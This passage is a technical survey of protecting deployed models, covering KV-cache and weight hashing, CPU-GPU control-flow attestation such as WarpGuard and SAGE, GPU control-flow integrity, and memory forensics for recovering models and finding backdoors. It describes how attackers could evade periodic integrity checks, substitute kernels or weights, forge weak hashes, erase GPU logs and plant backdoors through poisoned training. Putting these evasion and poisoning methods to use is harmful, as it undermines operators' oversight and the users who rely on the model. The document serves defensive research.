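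Intermediate results need protection too. A language model keeps some of them in a KV cache to avoid processing earlier tokens again, and a server can share blocks of this cache among requests that begin with the same text. One flipped bit in a shared block can therefore affect many users. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block after the GPU calculates it and checking the hash at every reuse. If the hash has changed, the server discards the block and recalculates it.

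The proposal copies the data to the CPU for hashing and allows fast hash functions that do not resist deliberate forgery. These functions are reasonable for detecting random bit flips, but an attacker who can write chosen values might construct a block with the same hash. The method also assumes that the weights are intact, because a damaged model would produce another bad block with a new, matching hash.

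### The cost of reading 140 gigabytes

On an ordinary GPU, an operator can hash all the weights at intervals. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, or 70 gigabytes on each of two GPUs. Assume that each GPU can read its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second and has its own link to the host at 64 gigabytes per second. If both GPUs work at the same time, the minimum times are:

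- inside each GPU: 70 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.021 seconds
- over each link to the host: 70 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.1 seconds

The speeds vary between machines. Spoczynski and Melara give a rougher figure for GPU memory of one terabyte per second or more, and at that speed the first check would take up to 70 milliseconds. If the two GPUs had to share one link, the second check would take 2.2 seconds.

These figures cover reading the weights but not hashing them. A single hash over the whole model would take minutes on a CPU, so the host would need to divide the work among its cores. It can do this with a Merkle tree, hashing each block of weights separately and then hashing the digests together in pairs until one remains. If that last digest is wrong, the operator can follow the tree down to the damaged block. Spoczynski and Melara build such trees on the GPU and claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte.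 That would require hashing at more than a terabyte per second, close to the memory speed they quote, so an operator should measure the delay before relying on this claim.

A model that uses all its weights for every token reads them once per step, so a full check inside the GPU adds about as much memory traffic as one more step. If hashing keeps up, running this check once a minute would take 0.035% of the GPU's time. Checking from the host at the same rate would occupy the link for 1.8% of each minute, in addition to the work on the CPU.

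Like Sentry, the fast check relies on a trustworthy GPU. An attacker who can alter GPU code could save the original versions of a few altered blocks and have the hashing routine read those instead. The slower check does the hashing on the host but still relies on both the driver and the GPU. An attacker with root could make the driver return clean bytes from the file on disk, and copying the code to the host involves the GPU's own hardware and page tables.

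Both checks run at intervals, so an attacker who knows the schedule can alter the weights just after one check and restore them before the next. Random timing makes this riskier for the attacker, but if the altered weights are present for six seconds in a minute, a single check at a random moment in that minute has only a one in ten chance of finding them.

The operator can also spread the work out by checking a random sixtieth of the blocks every second. The total amount of checking stays the same, and the attacker cannot predict which blocks will be checked next. A block that stays altered has a (59/60)^300 chance, or about 0.6%, of going unchecked for five minutes. By then, the server may already have sent thousands of replies.

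## Attesting CPU and GPU execution together

A model with the right weights in device memory still gives wrong answers if the GPU runs the wrong code on them. An operator can check for this through attestation, in which a machine sends a verifier evidence of the software it has loaded or run. The verifier is a program the operator trusts, often on another computer. It compares the evidence with a record of what the machine should be running.

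Most attestation research covers only the CPU, and the systems for GPUs have mainly checked code before it runs. WarpGuard instead follows the code on both processors as it runs.

### Checking GPU code before it runs

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) describes a way to check GPU code on an NVIDIA A100 without any special security hardware on the GPU. The verifier runs on the host in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. It copies a small test program to the GPU and sends it random numbers. The test program uses them to compute a checksum of its own code, and the verifier repeats the computation and compares the results. The random numbers change every time, so an attacker cannot prepare the answer in advance.

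An attacker could still replace the test program with one that computes the checksum from a clean copy of the original. SAGE detects this by timing the reply. The test program keeps the whole GPU busy and reads its own code in an unpredictable order. A replacement would therefore have to inspect every read, and the extra instructions would take time. In one experiment, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. Adding a single instruction that did nothing raised the average to 0.4977 seconds.

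If the right checksum arrives in time, the test program hashes the user's GPU kernel together with another random number. The verifier checks this hash too. The test program itself then starts the kernel, so an attacker cannot swap in a different kernel at the last moment. The kernel then runs at normal speed.

The timing experiment left out a protection in the design: the test program is supposed to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, to stop an attacker from running a modified copy elsewhere in memory. With that protection on, the program used only 75% of the GPU's peak capacity, which leaves an attacker room for extra instructions. Ivanov and colleagues found a way to use the full capacity again, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes to compute the expected answer, depending on the CPU, which they considered impractical.

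SAGE also relies on the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, although it assumes that the attacker controls the operating system. Much of the driver runs in the operating system's kernel, so such an attacker could change it. The SAGE paper suggests moving the driver into the enclave but leaves this to future work.

The check is also slow for a model that uses many GPU kernels, because SAGE has to start again for each new kernel. A check took about 760 million clock cycles, 3.5 times as long as multiplying two 6,400-by-6,400 matrices on the same GPU. Ivanov and colleagues list support for software that divides work between the CPU and GPU, such as TensorFlow, among the open problems.

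*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also checks GPU programs at load time, but by analysing what the code could do. Neither approach records what happens after the launch. Guo and colleagues demonstrated that an input that overflows a buffer can send the GPU to the wrong instructions. This can happen without any change to the GPU kernel that SAGE checked.

### Recording the path a program takes

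An attack of this kind alters a program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run. Control-flow attestation sends the verifier evidence of that order. *C-FLAT* (2016) describes an early system for small embedded computers and reports a test on syringe pump software. C-FLAT condenses the running program's path into a fingerprint. The verifier uses the fingerprint, along with an ordinary check of the code, to determine whether the program took a legitimate path.

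A fingerprint can show that something went wrong but not where. The number of legitimate paths also grows quickly. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has over a billion paths, too many to list in advance. According to *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025), recent systems therefore send a full log of the program's jumps, calls and returns.

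*HPCCFA* (2026) contrasts attestation, which lets someone verify that the program followed the expected path, with control-flow integrity, which blocks certain attacks as they happen. Attestation does not stop an attack and may reveal it too late to prevent harm, but it does provide evidence to someone outside the machine.

The verifier receives the log only if the machine sends it. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) points out that an attacker with full control of a machine's software may withhold the log. Some systems therefore pause the program until the verifier confirms that it has received and accepted the log. Where a pause would be dangerous, as in a moving robot, the operator can at least treat a missing log as an alarm.

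### Five ways to attack a program on two processors

Lindenmeier and colleagues, a team of NVIDIA and university researchers, published WarpGuard in July 2026. They describe it as the first system to attest CPU and GPU execution together, and they designed it to detect five kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered CPU control flow | Diverts the host program to code that should not run at that point | Log of the host program's path |
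| Altered GPU control flow | Diverts a running GPU kernel, for example by overwriting a return address | Log of the GPU kernel's path |
| Modified GPU code | Changes a GPU kernel in host memory before the GPU receives it | Hash of the GPU kernel |
| Substituted GPU kernel | Makes the host launch a different but genuine GPU kernel | Hash of the GPU kernel and the place that launched it |
| Changed launch settings | Changes the number or arrangement of threads | Launch settings and the place that used them |

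Kernel substitution is the clearest reason to attest the CPU and GPU together. In WarpGuard's example, an attacker makes a robot run the wrong vision model. The host program can follow its normal path up to the launch because the attacker has changed only the data that selects the GPU kernel. The substituted kernel is unmodified and also follows a normal path. Separate checks of the CPU and GPU would both pass, because the only error is that this launch ran the wrong kernel.

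### How WarpGuard checks a run

WarpGuard needs a reference, which the operator prepares before deployment from a clean copy of the software on a trusted machine. WarpGuard divides each program into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that always run from start to finish without a jump. It then builds one control-flow graph for the host program and one for each GPU kernel. Each graph lists the blocks and the moves the code allows between them.

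A set of launch policies connects the graphs. For each place in the host program that launches a GPU kernel, a policy lists the hashes of the kernels that may be launched there and the permitted number and arrangement of threads. In the robot, the policy for the obstacle-avoidance routine would list only the obstacle detector's kernels.

When the program starts, the verifier sends a fresh challenge so that an attacker cannot replay the log of an earlier run. Monitoring code in the host program then records each basic block and the thread that ran it. When the program requests a GPU kernel launch through CUDA, WarpGuard intercepts the request and creates a launch record containing the request's location in the host program, a hash of the kernel, the launch settings, and a counter that goes up with every launch.

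On the GPU, WarpGuard inserts monitoring code at the start of each basic block. Logging every thread separately would produce far too much data. The active threads in a warp of 32 execute the same instruction together, so one thread can write a record for the whole warp. Each 16-byte record identifies the block, the warp and the active threads. If 1,024 threads each pass through 1,000 blocks, the log takes up about half a megabyte instead of 16 megabytes.

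When threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another, switching off the threads that didn't take the current one. For each branch, one of the threads that took it writes a record, so the log includes every branch taken.

The verifier compares the host's log with the host program's graph, thread by thread, and looks up each launch record in the policies. If the GPU kernel's hash appears nowhere in the reference, someone has modified the code. If the hash belongs to a different launch site, someone has substituted one GPU kernel for another. The verifier also compares the launch settings with the permitted values. It then uses the launch counter to find the matching GPU log and checks that every block in the log belongs to that GPU kernel and that the graph allows each move to the next block.

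Lindenmeier and colleagues considered sending a single hash of each GPU log to save bandwidth, but found that computing it slowed the GPU too much. The hash also would not have shown where in a long run the path went wrong.

### The effect on speed

The researchers tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, with 8 gigabytes of memory shared between its CPU and GPU. They used TensorRT, NVIDIA's closed-source inference software, to run eight neural networks for tasks such as classifying images and detecting objects.

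Recording every basic block made the networks run 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the start of each function on the GPU reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. ResNet-50, an image classifier, handled 20.5 queries a second with basic-block tracing and 82.1 with function-level tracing; the 15.5-fold slowdown implies about 318 without tracing. Function-level tracing would therefore be fast enough for a robot whose camera takes 30 pictures a second, but basic-block tracing would not.

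The faster setting provides less protection because it assumes that a diverted program will eventually enter a function in the wrong order. If the GPU follows the wrong path inside a function and then leaves it normally, the log looks the same as in a clean run.

Basic-block tracing made two networks almost unusable. YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, ran at 0.22 queries a second, or one picture every four and a half seconds, and a network that sharpens images ran at 0.32. Tracing them produced 1.2 million and 3.2 million records per launch, respectively, compared with at most 42,000 for the other six networks, and the host could not collect and check that many fast enough.

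For most programs, though, the main source of overhead was the tools that insert the monitoring code, DynamoRIO on the CPU and NVBit on the GPU. In small test programs, each slowed execution by up to about five times on its own, and for NVBit this was true even when the inserted code did nothing. The tools also take time to prepare each GPU kernel. One scientific program that normally finishes in 0.56 seconds spent 63.7 seconds on this preparation. A model server that launches the same GPU kernels for weeks would prepare them only once, so the overhead of the records themselves matters more for inference.

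The paper cites lower-overhead systems for CPUs, which use tracing hardware in Intel and Arm processors and slow programs by less than 5%. NVIDIA offers no public equivalent for its GPUs. gpu_ext slows GPU programs much less than NVBit does, but it needs the code in PTX form, and a closed-source library may not include PTX.

### What the researchers tested

Of the five attacks, Lindenmeier and colleagues ran only the one on GPU control flow. They adapted Guo and colleagues' overflow to the Jetson, so that a function in a GPU kernel returned to the wrong place and the GPU entered another function that should never have run. The verifier accepted that function's blocks individually because they were in the kernel's graph, but it raised an alarm because the graph allowed no move from the first function to the second. A run of the same program without the attack passed.

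The researchers had to add an unused call to the second function so that WarpGuard would include that function in the graph and monitor it. An attacker might choose code that WarpGuard does not monitor, which would leave no records. The verifier could still detect the attack if the next recorded block did not fit the previous one, but the experiment did not test this case.

The paper argues from WarpGuard's design that it would detect the three attacks that involve a launch. But the prototype's launch policies were empty, so the verifier prints the launches it received and a person has to compare them with what the program should have done. The prototype also collects the host's log without checking it, which the paper leaves to existing systems for CPUs. Nobody has therefore shown WarpGuard catching the robot's wrong vision model automatically, and the measured slowdowns exclude the work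 of checking the host's path.

The prototype's graphs could also be stricter. They let a function return to any place that calls it, not only the one that made the current call, so the verifier would not detect an attack that diverts a return to another genuine caller. The verifier also skips its check of the next move when the threads of a warp rejoin after a branch.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the eight networks. Because a correct graph contains every legitimate path, false alarms should be rarer than with ShadowScope, which compares noisy counter readings. Most false alarms would come from mistakes in the graph or the policies.

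### Several GPU kernels at one launch site

How well WarpGuard detects substitution depends on how the host program launches GPU kernels. Some programs have a separate launch request for each kernel, which allows a strict policy for each request. Others may send many kernels through one shared routine, and the policy for that routine has to permit all of them. If the robot's program worked this way, the wrong vision model would pass the check. The host's log could help because it contains the path that led to the shared routine, but the check in the paper uses only the location of the launch request.

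Attackers can also make the robot choose the wrong vision model without altering the program's control flow, by falsifying the data behind the choice. The program would then take a legitimate path, so every block, launch site and GPU kernel would match the reference. *SoK* (2024), a survey of runtime integrity, describes a separate technique, data-flow attestation, that checks how a program uses its data. WarpGuard does not include it.

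Permitted launch settings are similarly difficult to specify. A classifier that always receives images of the same size can have one fixed set of permitted values, but in a language model, the number of threads may change with the length of the conversation. A policy that permits too few values would cause false alarms, while one that permits a wide range would give an attacker more freedom. A better policy would calculate the expected settings from the length of each request, if the verifier has a trustworthy record of that length.

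### Whether the log is trustworthy

According to *SoK*, attestation needs trustworthy components to measure the software, store the secret keys and sign the report. WarpGuard relies on the operating system for its launch counter and its connection to the verifier. An attacker who gains root access, as in GPUBreach, could forge all the evidence.

The prototype's evidence collector runs in the same process as the host program. Even without root, an attacker who takes over the host program through a bug may be able to change the evidence before it leaves the machine. A production version would need to put the collector in a separate process. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest this change to improve speed.

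The GPU's log has the same weakness. Until the host collects the records, they sit in memory that the monitored GPU kernel can write to, so a diverted GPU kernel could erase the record of its diversion. A smaller buffer shortens this interval, but the GPU then has to stop more often to empty it. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to find the buffer because it can be almost anywhere in memory. This protection is modest, since Guo and colleagues and Roels and colleagues found address randomisation on NVIDIA GPUs to be weak or missing.

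The hash of each GPU kernel is easier to fix. The prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit function that does not resist forgery, so an attacker could construct altered code with the same hash. The paper is also inconsistent about what the hash covers. Its security argument refers to all the bytes of every instruction, but its description of the prototype mentions only each instruction's position and opcode, the part that specifies the operation. If the hash covers only those, an attacker could change the number that an instruction adds without changing the hash.

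A cryptographic hash of the complete code would solve both problems with little overhead, because WarpGuard computes it only once for each GPU kernel and then reuses it. But the reused hash would not reflect a later change in device memory, such as GPUBreach's altered instruction in cuBLAS. Basic-block tracing might reveal such a change if the GPU moved between blocks in a way that the graph forbids, but not if it only took the wrong one of two permitted branches.

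### Stopping a diverted GPU kernel

Lindenmeier and colleagues wrote that they knew of no control-flow integrity system for GPUs, but Santos-Grueiro (2026) had described one a month earlier in *WarpGuard: Protected-Site Control-Flow Integrity for CUDA SASS Binaries*. Lindenmeier and colleagues' system is also called WarpGuard, but the two are otherwise unrelated.

Santos-Grueiro's system protects only GPU code and relies on the host being trustworthy. Software on the host analyses each GPU kernel and adds checks that run on the GPU. When a GPU kernel calls a function, the system records where the function should return and adds a tag computed with a secret key. Before the function returns, the system compares the actual destination with the record and stops the GPU kernel if they differ. An attacker who overwrites the record cannot produce a valid tag without the key. The check also ties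 each return to the specific call that was made, which the graphs of Lindenmeier and colleagues do not. For jumps whose destination the program looks up in memory, the system keeps a list of permitted destinations.

Santos-Grueiro tested the system mainly on a laptop with an RTX 4070. When attacks targeted returns and jumps that the system could protect, it stopped the GPU kernel before the attack diverted execution. It cannot protect every jump, because compiled code does not always show the legitimate destinations. When a jump has several legitimate destinations, an attacker can still choose among them, as with the GPU kernels at a shared launch site.

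The study's collection of 77 compiled GPU files contained 1,343 function returns. Santos-Grueiro found no naturally occurring bug in third-party software that let an attacker divert one, though this does not rule out such bugs in other software. Several public programs also keep function addresses in device memory, where a stray write could change them.

Speed is again the main obstacle. With NVBit, programs took roughly nine to ten times as long, and almost none of the extra time came from the security checks. Santos-Grueiro also built a version that patches the machine code in advance instead of using NVBit, but it works only on code that someone has reviewed for one GPU generation. It found places it could protect in 17 of 59 selected GPU files.

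An operator could in principle combine the two approaches, using one system to stop the GPU kernel and the other to report what led up to the attack. A robot would then need a safe response, such as braking, when its obstacle detector stops, because an attacker who can trigger the check at will can switch the detector off.

### Code and weights outside the reference

Frameworks such as PyTorch can compile GPU kernels while a program runs. A reference prepared in advance contains no graphs or hashes for this code, so the verifier would have to reject it or let it run unchecked. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave the problem to future work. Until someone solves it, an operator who wants this kind of attestation has to compile every GPU kernel before deployment and turn off compilation at run time.

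WarpGuard also excludes attacks that insert new code into device memory. Such code would contain no monitoring instructions, so it would write no records. The researchers recommend that future GPUs enforce execute permissions, as CPUs do.

Finally, WarpGuard does not check weights, so it would usually miss an attacker who overwrites them in device memory.

An attacker may be able to substitute one model for another without overwriting anything. WarpGuard's launch record covers the number and arrangement of threads but not the memory addresses that the host passes to the GPU kernel. Two models with the same structure can share all their GPU kernels and differ only in their weights. If both sets of weights are in device memory, an attacker can pass the address of the wrong set, and all of WarpGuard's checks would still succeed. To detect this, the launch record would have to include the address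 of the weights, and the operator would have to check the bytes stored there.

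## Recovering a deployed model from two memories

Checking the weights in device memory requires something to compare them with. The publisher of a model that never changes can sign a hash of it, but some models keep learning after release. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) gives the examples of Apple's Face ID, which retrains on new pictures of the phone's owner, and Tesla's cars. Each device ends up with its own weights, which nobody has signed. If one of these models causes an accident, an investigator has to extract the weights from that device before testing them.

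A stored copy of a model may be encrypted or out of date, and reloading it would lose any change that exists only in memory. Oygenblik and colleagues therefore built AiP, which rebuilds a running model from snapshots of main memory and device memory and restarts it on the investigator's computer. They describe AiP as the first system to combine the two kinds of snapshot for this purpose.

### What each memory lacks

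Machine learning frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch keep their description of a model in main memory. This description includes each layer's name, type and shape, and leads to a pointer to the layer's weights. When the model runs on a discrete GPU, that pointer usually points to the GPU's own memory, so a snapshot of main memory alone may contain the network's complete architecture but none of its weights.

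A snapshot of device memory has the opposite problem. Oygenblik and colleagues found that the frameworks do all their bookkeeping on the host and store plain lists of numbers in the GPU's memory, one after another, with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. An investigator who extracted the right 864 numbers still could not tell whether they were a 24-by-36 table or 32 small image filters.

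### One layer with 864 weights

The paper's example is the first layer of a MobileNetV1 network that recognises traffic signs. This layer is a convolution, which slides small filters across an image. It has 32 filters, each covering three by three pixels in three colour channels, so its shape is 3×3×3×32. That gives it 864 of the network's roughly 21 million weights.

AiP starts with the snapshot of main memory. It searches the operating system's list of running processes for the Python program, then looks for Python's garbage collector, which tracks objects so that it can free the ones no longer in use. The collector's records lead to the object that represents the whole model. AiP recognises this object by its type name, confirms the match by checking its components, and follows its pointers to the layers. It now has the first layer's name, type and shape.

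In TensorFlow, the Python objects have no direct pointer to the weights, so AiP searches the program's memory again for lower-level objects that match the layer's known details. The search also finds outdated objects, because TensorFlow can release a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weights) without erasing its description. In the example, AiP finds three candidate pointers for the 864 weights.

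AiP checks all three pointers against the GPU snapshot, which shows the address ranges the program was using. It rejects two of them because they lead outside those ranges and belong to objects with a reference count of zero, which means no part of the program was still using those objects. The third pointer leads to a valid range. AiP reads 864 numbers from that address and arranges them as 32 filters.

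Larger models leave many more leftover tensors in memory. For ResNet-152 on one version of TensorFlow, AiP discarded 849 tensors that had a plausible shape and size but a broken pointer or a reference count of zero. It discarded none in PyTorch, whose model objects link directly to their weights.

### Starting the model again

Address randomisation makes the old pointers useless in a new process, so AiP creates an empty model with the same layers and copies each layer's weights into a NumPy array, a common Python format. It checks that the number of weights fits the shape, and TensorFlow or PyTorch then converts the array into its own format and attaches it to the layer. The investigator's machine does not have to match the original. The researchers took their snapshots on a Linux computer with a GTX 1080 Ti and restarted the models under Windows on a GTX 1070.

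AiP can also recover the model's input, such as the pixels of a camera image. After an accident, the recovered input might show what the model was processing, if the program had not yet overwritten it.

AiP does not bring over the GPU code. The rebuilt model uses the investigator's own libraries, so a change like GPUBreach's altered cuBLAS instruction would not appear in it. If the deployed model failed on an input that the rebuilt one handles correctly, the investigator should therefore suspect the code or the launch settings before the weights.

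### Results on 30 models

Oygenblik and colleagues tested five networks, four for images and one for film reviews, on three versions of each framework. AiP recovered every layer and every weight in all 30 cases.

| Framework | Models | Weights per model (millions) | Recovery time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 | 15 | 2.8 to 94.6 | 1,046 to 21,307 |
| PyTorch 1.6, 1.10 and 1.11 | 15 | 0.9 to 60.3 | 74 to 648 |

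The longest recovery took almost six hours. Recovery is slower on TensorFlow because AiP has to work through more intermediate objects and discard the leftovers. The number of weights has less effect on recovery time: on TensorFlow 2.3, a text model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than ResNet-152 with 94.6 million. The researchers conclude that AiP scales well to large models, but a language model with 70 billion weights has about 740 times as many as the largest model they tested.

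The paper reports that each rebuilt model had the same accuracy as its original on the same test data, to a tenth of a percentage point, as evidence that the two models were the same. Matching accuracy would not reveal a few wrong weights. A byte-by-byte comparison of the weights would be stronger evidence, but the paper does not report one.

In another experiment, the researchers trained two networks continuously and took ten snapshots of each, five minutes apart. From the fifth snapshot to the eighth, a tenth of the training images carried a backdoor trigger. The trigger's success rate rose from almost zero to about 98% in one network and 100% in the other, while accuracy on normal images barely changed. The backdoor remained in the last two snapshots, after training had returned to clean images. AiP recovered the model from all 20 snapshots, so an operator who kept regular snapshots could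 narrow down when a backdoor had appeared.

### Looking for a backdoor after a crash

Oygenblik and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes, to test whether recovering its model helps an investigation. The model had passed its tests before release but kept learning on the road, where an attacker slipped images containing a trigger into its training data. These images created a backdoor that made the model read signs with the trigger as speed limits.

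An investigator without access to the weights can use only a black-box test, which sends inputs to the model and examines the outputs. For this test, the researchers chose AEVA, a published method. They tested the model that AiP had recovered with Neural Cleanse, a white-box test, which uses the weights. For each type of sign, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify any image as that sign. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's chosen sign, so the pattern for that sign should be unusually small.

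The researchers tried two networks, four kinds of trigger and three proportions of marked training images, which makes 24 poisoned runs. The success rates in the table are for marked images.

| Trigger | Success rate, ResNet-152 (%) | Success rate, MobileNetV1 (%) | Backdoor found, white-box | Backdoor found, black-box | False alarms, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.4 to 99.4 | 98.7 to 99.6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 |
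| Pattern | 6.1 to 12.9 | 3.6 to 10.0 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Pixel | 34.2 to 69.6 | 1.3 to 9.9 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| Watermark | 79.2 to 88.1 | 90.1 to 91.2 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 |

The white-box test flagged the speed-limit sign in all 24 poisoned runs. The paper's text says 32, but its table reaches 32 only by including the eight runs with clean training data. In four of the poisoned runs, the test also flagged a second class by mistake. An investigator could recognise these false alarms because the pattern for the speed-limit sign was much smaller than the one for the second class.

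AEVA found no backdoor. It reports one when its anomaly score reaches 4, but the speed-limit sign never scored above 2.572. AEVA also took between 41 and 58 hours per model, while Neural Cleanse took about an hour and a half. Even after adding six hours for the slowest recovery, the white-box route was more than five times faster.

These results support recovering the model more strongly than they support trusting the test's verdict. The researchers compared only one method of each kind, so another black-box test might do better. The attacker's target was also the speed-limit sign in every run, so a faulty test that always flagged that sign would have scored 24 out of 24 too. Nine of the backdoors worked less than 13% of the time, which makes it more surprising that the test found them all. The eight clean runs could show whether the test flags that sign even when there is no backdoor. The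 table lists no flagged sign for them, but it gives no running times either, so it is unclear whether the researchers ran the tests on the clean models.

Finding a backdoor in the model does not prove that the backdoor caused the crash. The investigator still has to find a sign near the scene with a mark that matches the backdoor's trigger, photograph the sign, and show that the rebuilt model misreads the photograph.

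### Recovering the model's own code

AiP rebuilds a model from the standard layers that TensorFlow and PyTorch provide. Many companies add their own layers to a public model, and the weights of such a layer are of little use without the code that applies them. *Achieving Zen*, which Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, extends the method to that code.

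Python compiles a program's source into simpler instructions called bytecode, which stay in main memory while the program runs. The Zen system recovers the bytecode and keeps the functions that the model's layers use. In a simulated investigation of a drone, this left 342 of 59,054 functions. Zen then compared the model's structure and code with a library of public models and found that the model came from YoloV5, an object detector. The drone's version had eight extra functions and three altered ones. Zen made these changes to an ordinary copy of YoloV5, which could then run the recovered model.

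The researchers tested Zen on seven public models and 14 customised versions of them. It identified the right origin for all 21 and got them all running. By comparison, exporting the layers and weights to ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, failed for 13 of the 14 customised versions because ONNX had no definitions for their new code.

The largest model was Llama 3, Meta's language model, with 8 billion weights. The researchers checked it by reading its output for 100 text samples and judging whether it made sense. This check would expose a garbled model but could easily miss a backdoor or a few wrong weights. The evidence is better for the image models, whose accuracy was the same before and after recovery.

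Zen contributes less to recovering a model from two memories. The computer in its experiments had an RTX A6000 GPU, but the paper describes a snapshot of main memory only. AiP needs a GPU snapshot whenever the weights are in device memory, so it is unclear how Zen obtained the weights or whether its models were using the GPU.

Zen also lists the differences between a model's Python code and the public version in readable form, so an investigator can see what someone changed. Zen might expose the wrong vision model in WarpGuard's robot example. But its comparison ignores the values of the weights, so two models with the same structure and code would look identical. It also covers only Python code, not the machine code of GPU kernels.

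### Taking both snapshots at the same moment

AiP's two snapshots come from slightly different times. The researchers first copied main memory with LiME, a tool for Linux, while the machine was running. They then used NVIDIA's debugger to stop the program and save its GPU memory. If the program moves a tensor between the two snapshots, a pointer in the first can lead to the wrong numbers in the second.

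The risk is small for weights, which normally stay at the same address while the model is loaded. It is greater for intermediate results such as a language model's KV cache, which changes with every token. The risk also grows with the amount of main memory, because copying it takes longer. The test computer had 16 gigabytes, whereas copying a terabyte at two gigabytes per second would take more than eight minutes.

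Software for saving and resuming long computations comes closer to capturing both memories in a single snapshot. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that blocks any CUDA call that would change the GPU's state, waits for current work to finish and then saves the program's state on both processors. The tool works with NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and the researchers tested it on models including the 8-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3.1. It does not slow the program down between snapshots.

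Stoyanov and colleagues designed CRIUgpu to recover from hardware failures, and it has some drawbacks as a forensic tool. It saves one program and the software it depends on, while a full copy of main memory also includes the operating system's kernel, where an intruder may have left traces. CRIUgpu also lets a running GPU kernel finish before saving, which can destroy evidence if an attacker has diverted that kernel. The debugger's snapshot shows the GPU kernel's threads and registers at the moment it stopped.

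LiME, the debugger and CRIUgpu, like other host tools, can give false results if an attacker has root. *Achieving Zen* assumes that nobody has corrupted or tampered with the memory image.

### Larger servers and other frameworks

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on a computer with one GPU. On a server with eight, each GPU may hold a slice of every layer, so the investigator needs a snapshot of all eight. Servers also often run a separate process for each GPU, so the same address can refer to different data in different processes. If two GPUs each held half of the layer in the traffic-sign example, AiP would find two blocks of 432 weights and would need the server's settings to determine how they fit together. CRIUgpu can save a program that uses several GPUs, but it does not interpret the saved data.

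Each framework also arranges its objects differently, so AiP needs a component that can parse the layout. Supporting a new version of TensorFlow or PyTorch required three to five extra definitions. Supporting a new framework takes more work because someone first has to find out how it stores its models, which would be especially laborious for closed-source software such as TensorRT. Weights in low-precision formats would also need further definitions. The framework versions used in the experiments are several years old.

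The artifact appendix to *AI Psychiatry* estimates that repeating each of the main experiments takes six days of a person's time, two days of computing and two terabytes of storage. The snapshots are so large that the researchers published them for only two models, both in PyTorch. Anyone who wants to check the slower and more complicated recovery from TensorFlow has to create new snapshots.

### Comparing weights or testing behaviour

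After recovering the model, the investigator still has to decide whether anyone has tampered with it. This is much easier if the weights should never have changed. The investigator can then load a clean copy on a trusted machine with the same settings, recover that model too, and compare the two layer by layer. The comparison would reveal the locations of the 70 bits that BridgeHammer flipped to plant a backdoor in ResNet-20, without a backdoor test.

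Comparison is less useful for a model that learns on the device, since most of its weights may have changed for legitimate reasons. Finding a backdoor then depends on a test such as Neural Cleanse, which suits classifiers with a short list of possible answers. A chatbot can produce any text, so it has no list of classes to test, and an attacker's trigger could be a phrase or a topic instead of a mark on an image. No experiment with AiP or Zen tested a language model for a backdoor.

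An operator can reduce this problem by saving a signed copy of the weights to another machine after each round of learning. The investigator could then compare the running model with the latest copy and look through the earlier ones for the first that misbehaves.

### When protection keeps the investigator out

AiP extracts a model without its owner's help, as a thief would want to do. *CloakLM* (2026) describes attackers with physical access to a GPU who copy its memory while it is running, and notes that existing methods of reconstructing a model depend on finding the weights in large continuous blocks. CloakLM scrambles the layout of the weights to stop these attackers. If the pointers in main memory then no longer lead to the weights in the right order, an investigator might need the scrambling information from the owner.

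Memory snapshots can expose users as well as models. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues deleted conversations in ten Android apps that run language models on the phone, then recovered them because the text and the KV cache had stayed in memory (*Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*). Their tool loads the model's weights from the phone's storage, so it would miss any change to the weights in memory. But the results show how much private data a snapshot of a chatbot server could contain.

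Hardware memory encryption, a part of confidential computing, protects against both kinds of exposure by preventing the machine's operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers, from reading a protected program's memory. It can block a forensic tool for the same reason. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge that encryption restricts memory collection and say that AiP would still work if an investigator obtained a complete snapshot. *Achieving Zen* assumes that encryption does not interfere. Neither paper offers a way to get the snapshot when memory is encrypted.

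The owner could prepare for a snapshot by building an export function into the protected program. On request, the program would save a copy of its own memory and encrypt the copy so that only the investigator's key could decrypt it. This would work even if the machine's operator were hostile, but anyone who gained control of the export function or the key could steal the model and its users' conversations. Because the program would create its own snapshot, an attacker who already controlled the program could also leave out the altered weights.

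## Confidential computing across the CPU and GPU

Most of the checks described so far depend on an honest host. Confidential computing reduces that dependence by having the hardware isolate a workload from the machine's operator and other software, and sign a report on what it has isolated. A publisher can then rent a server and require a valid report before releasing the decryption key for its model.

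CPUs offered this protection before GPUs did. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, which is a software-simulated computer with its own operating system. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system cannot obtain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) names two research designs for extending this protection to GPUs. Graviton (2018) changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but its designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. HIX (2019) changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, but it did not protect against hardware attacks on that connection or on GPU memory.

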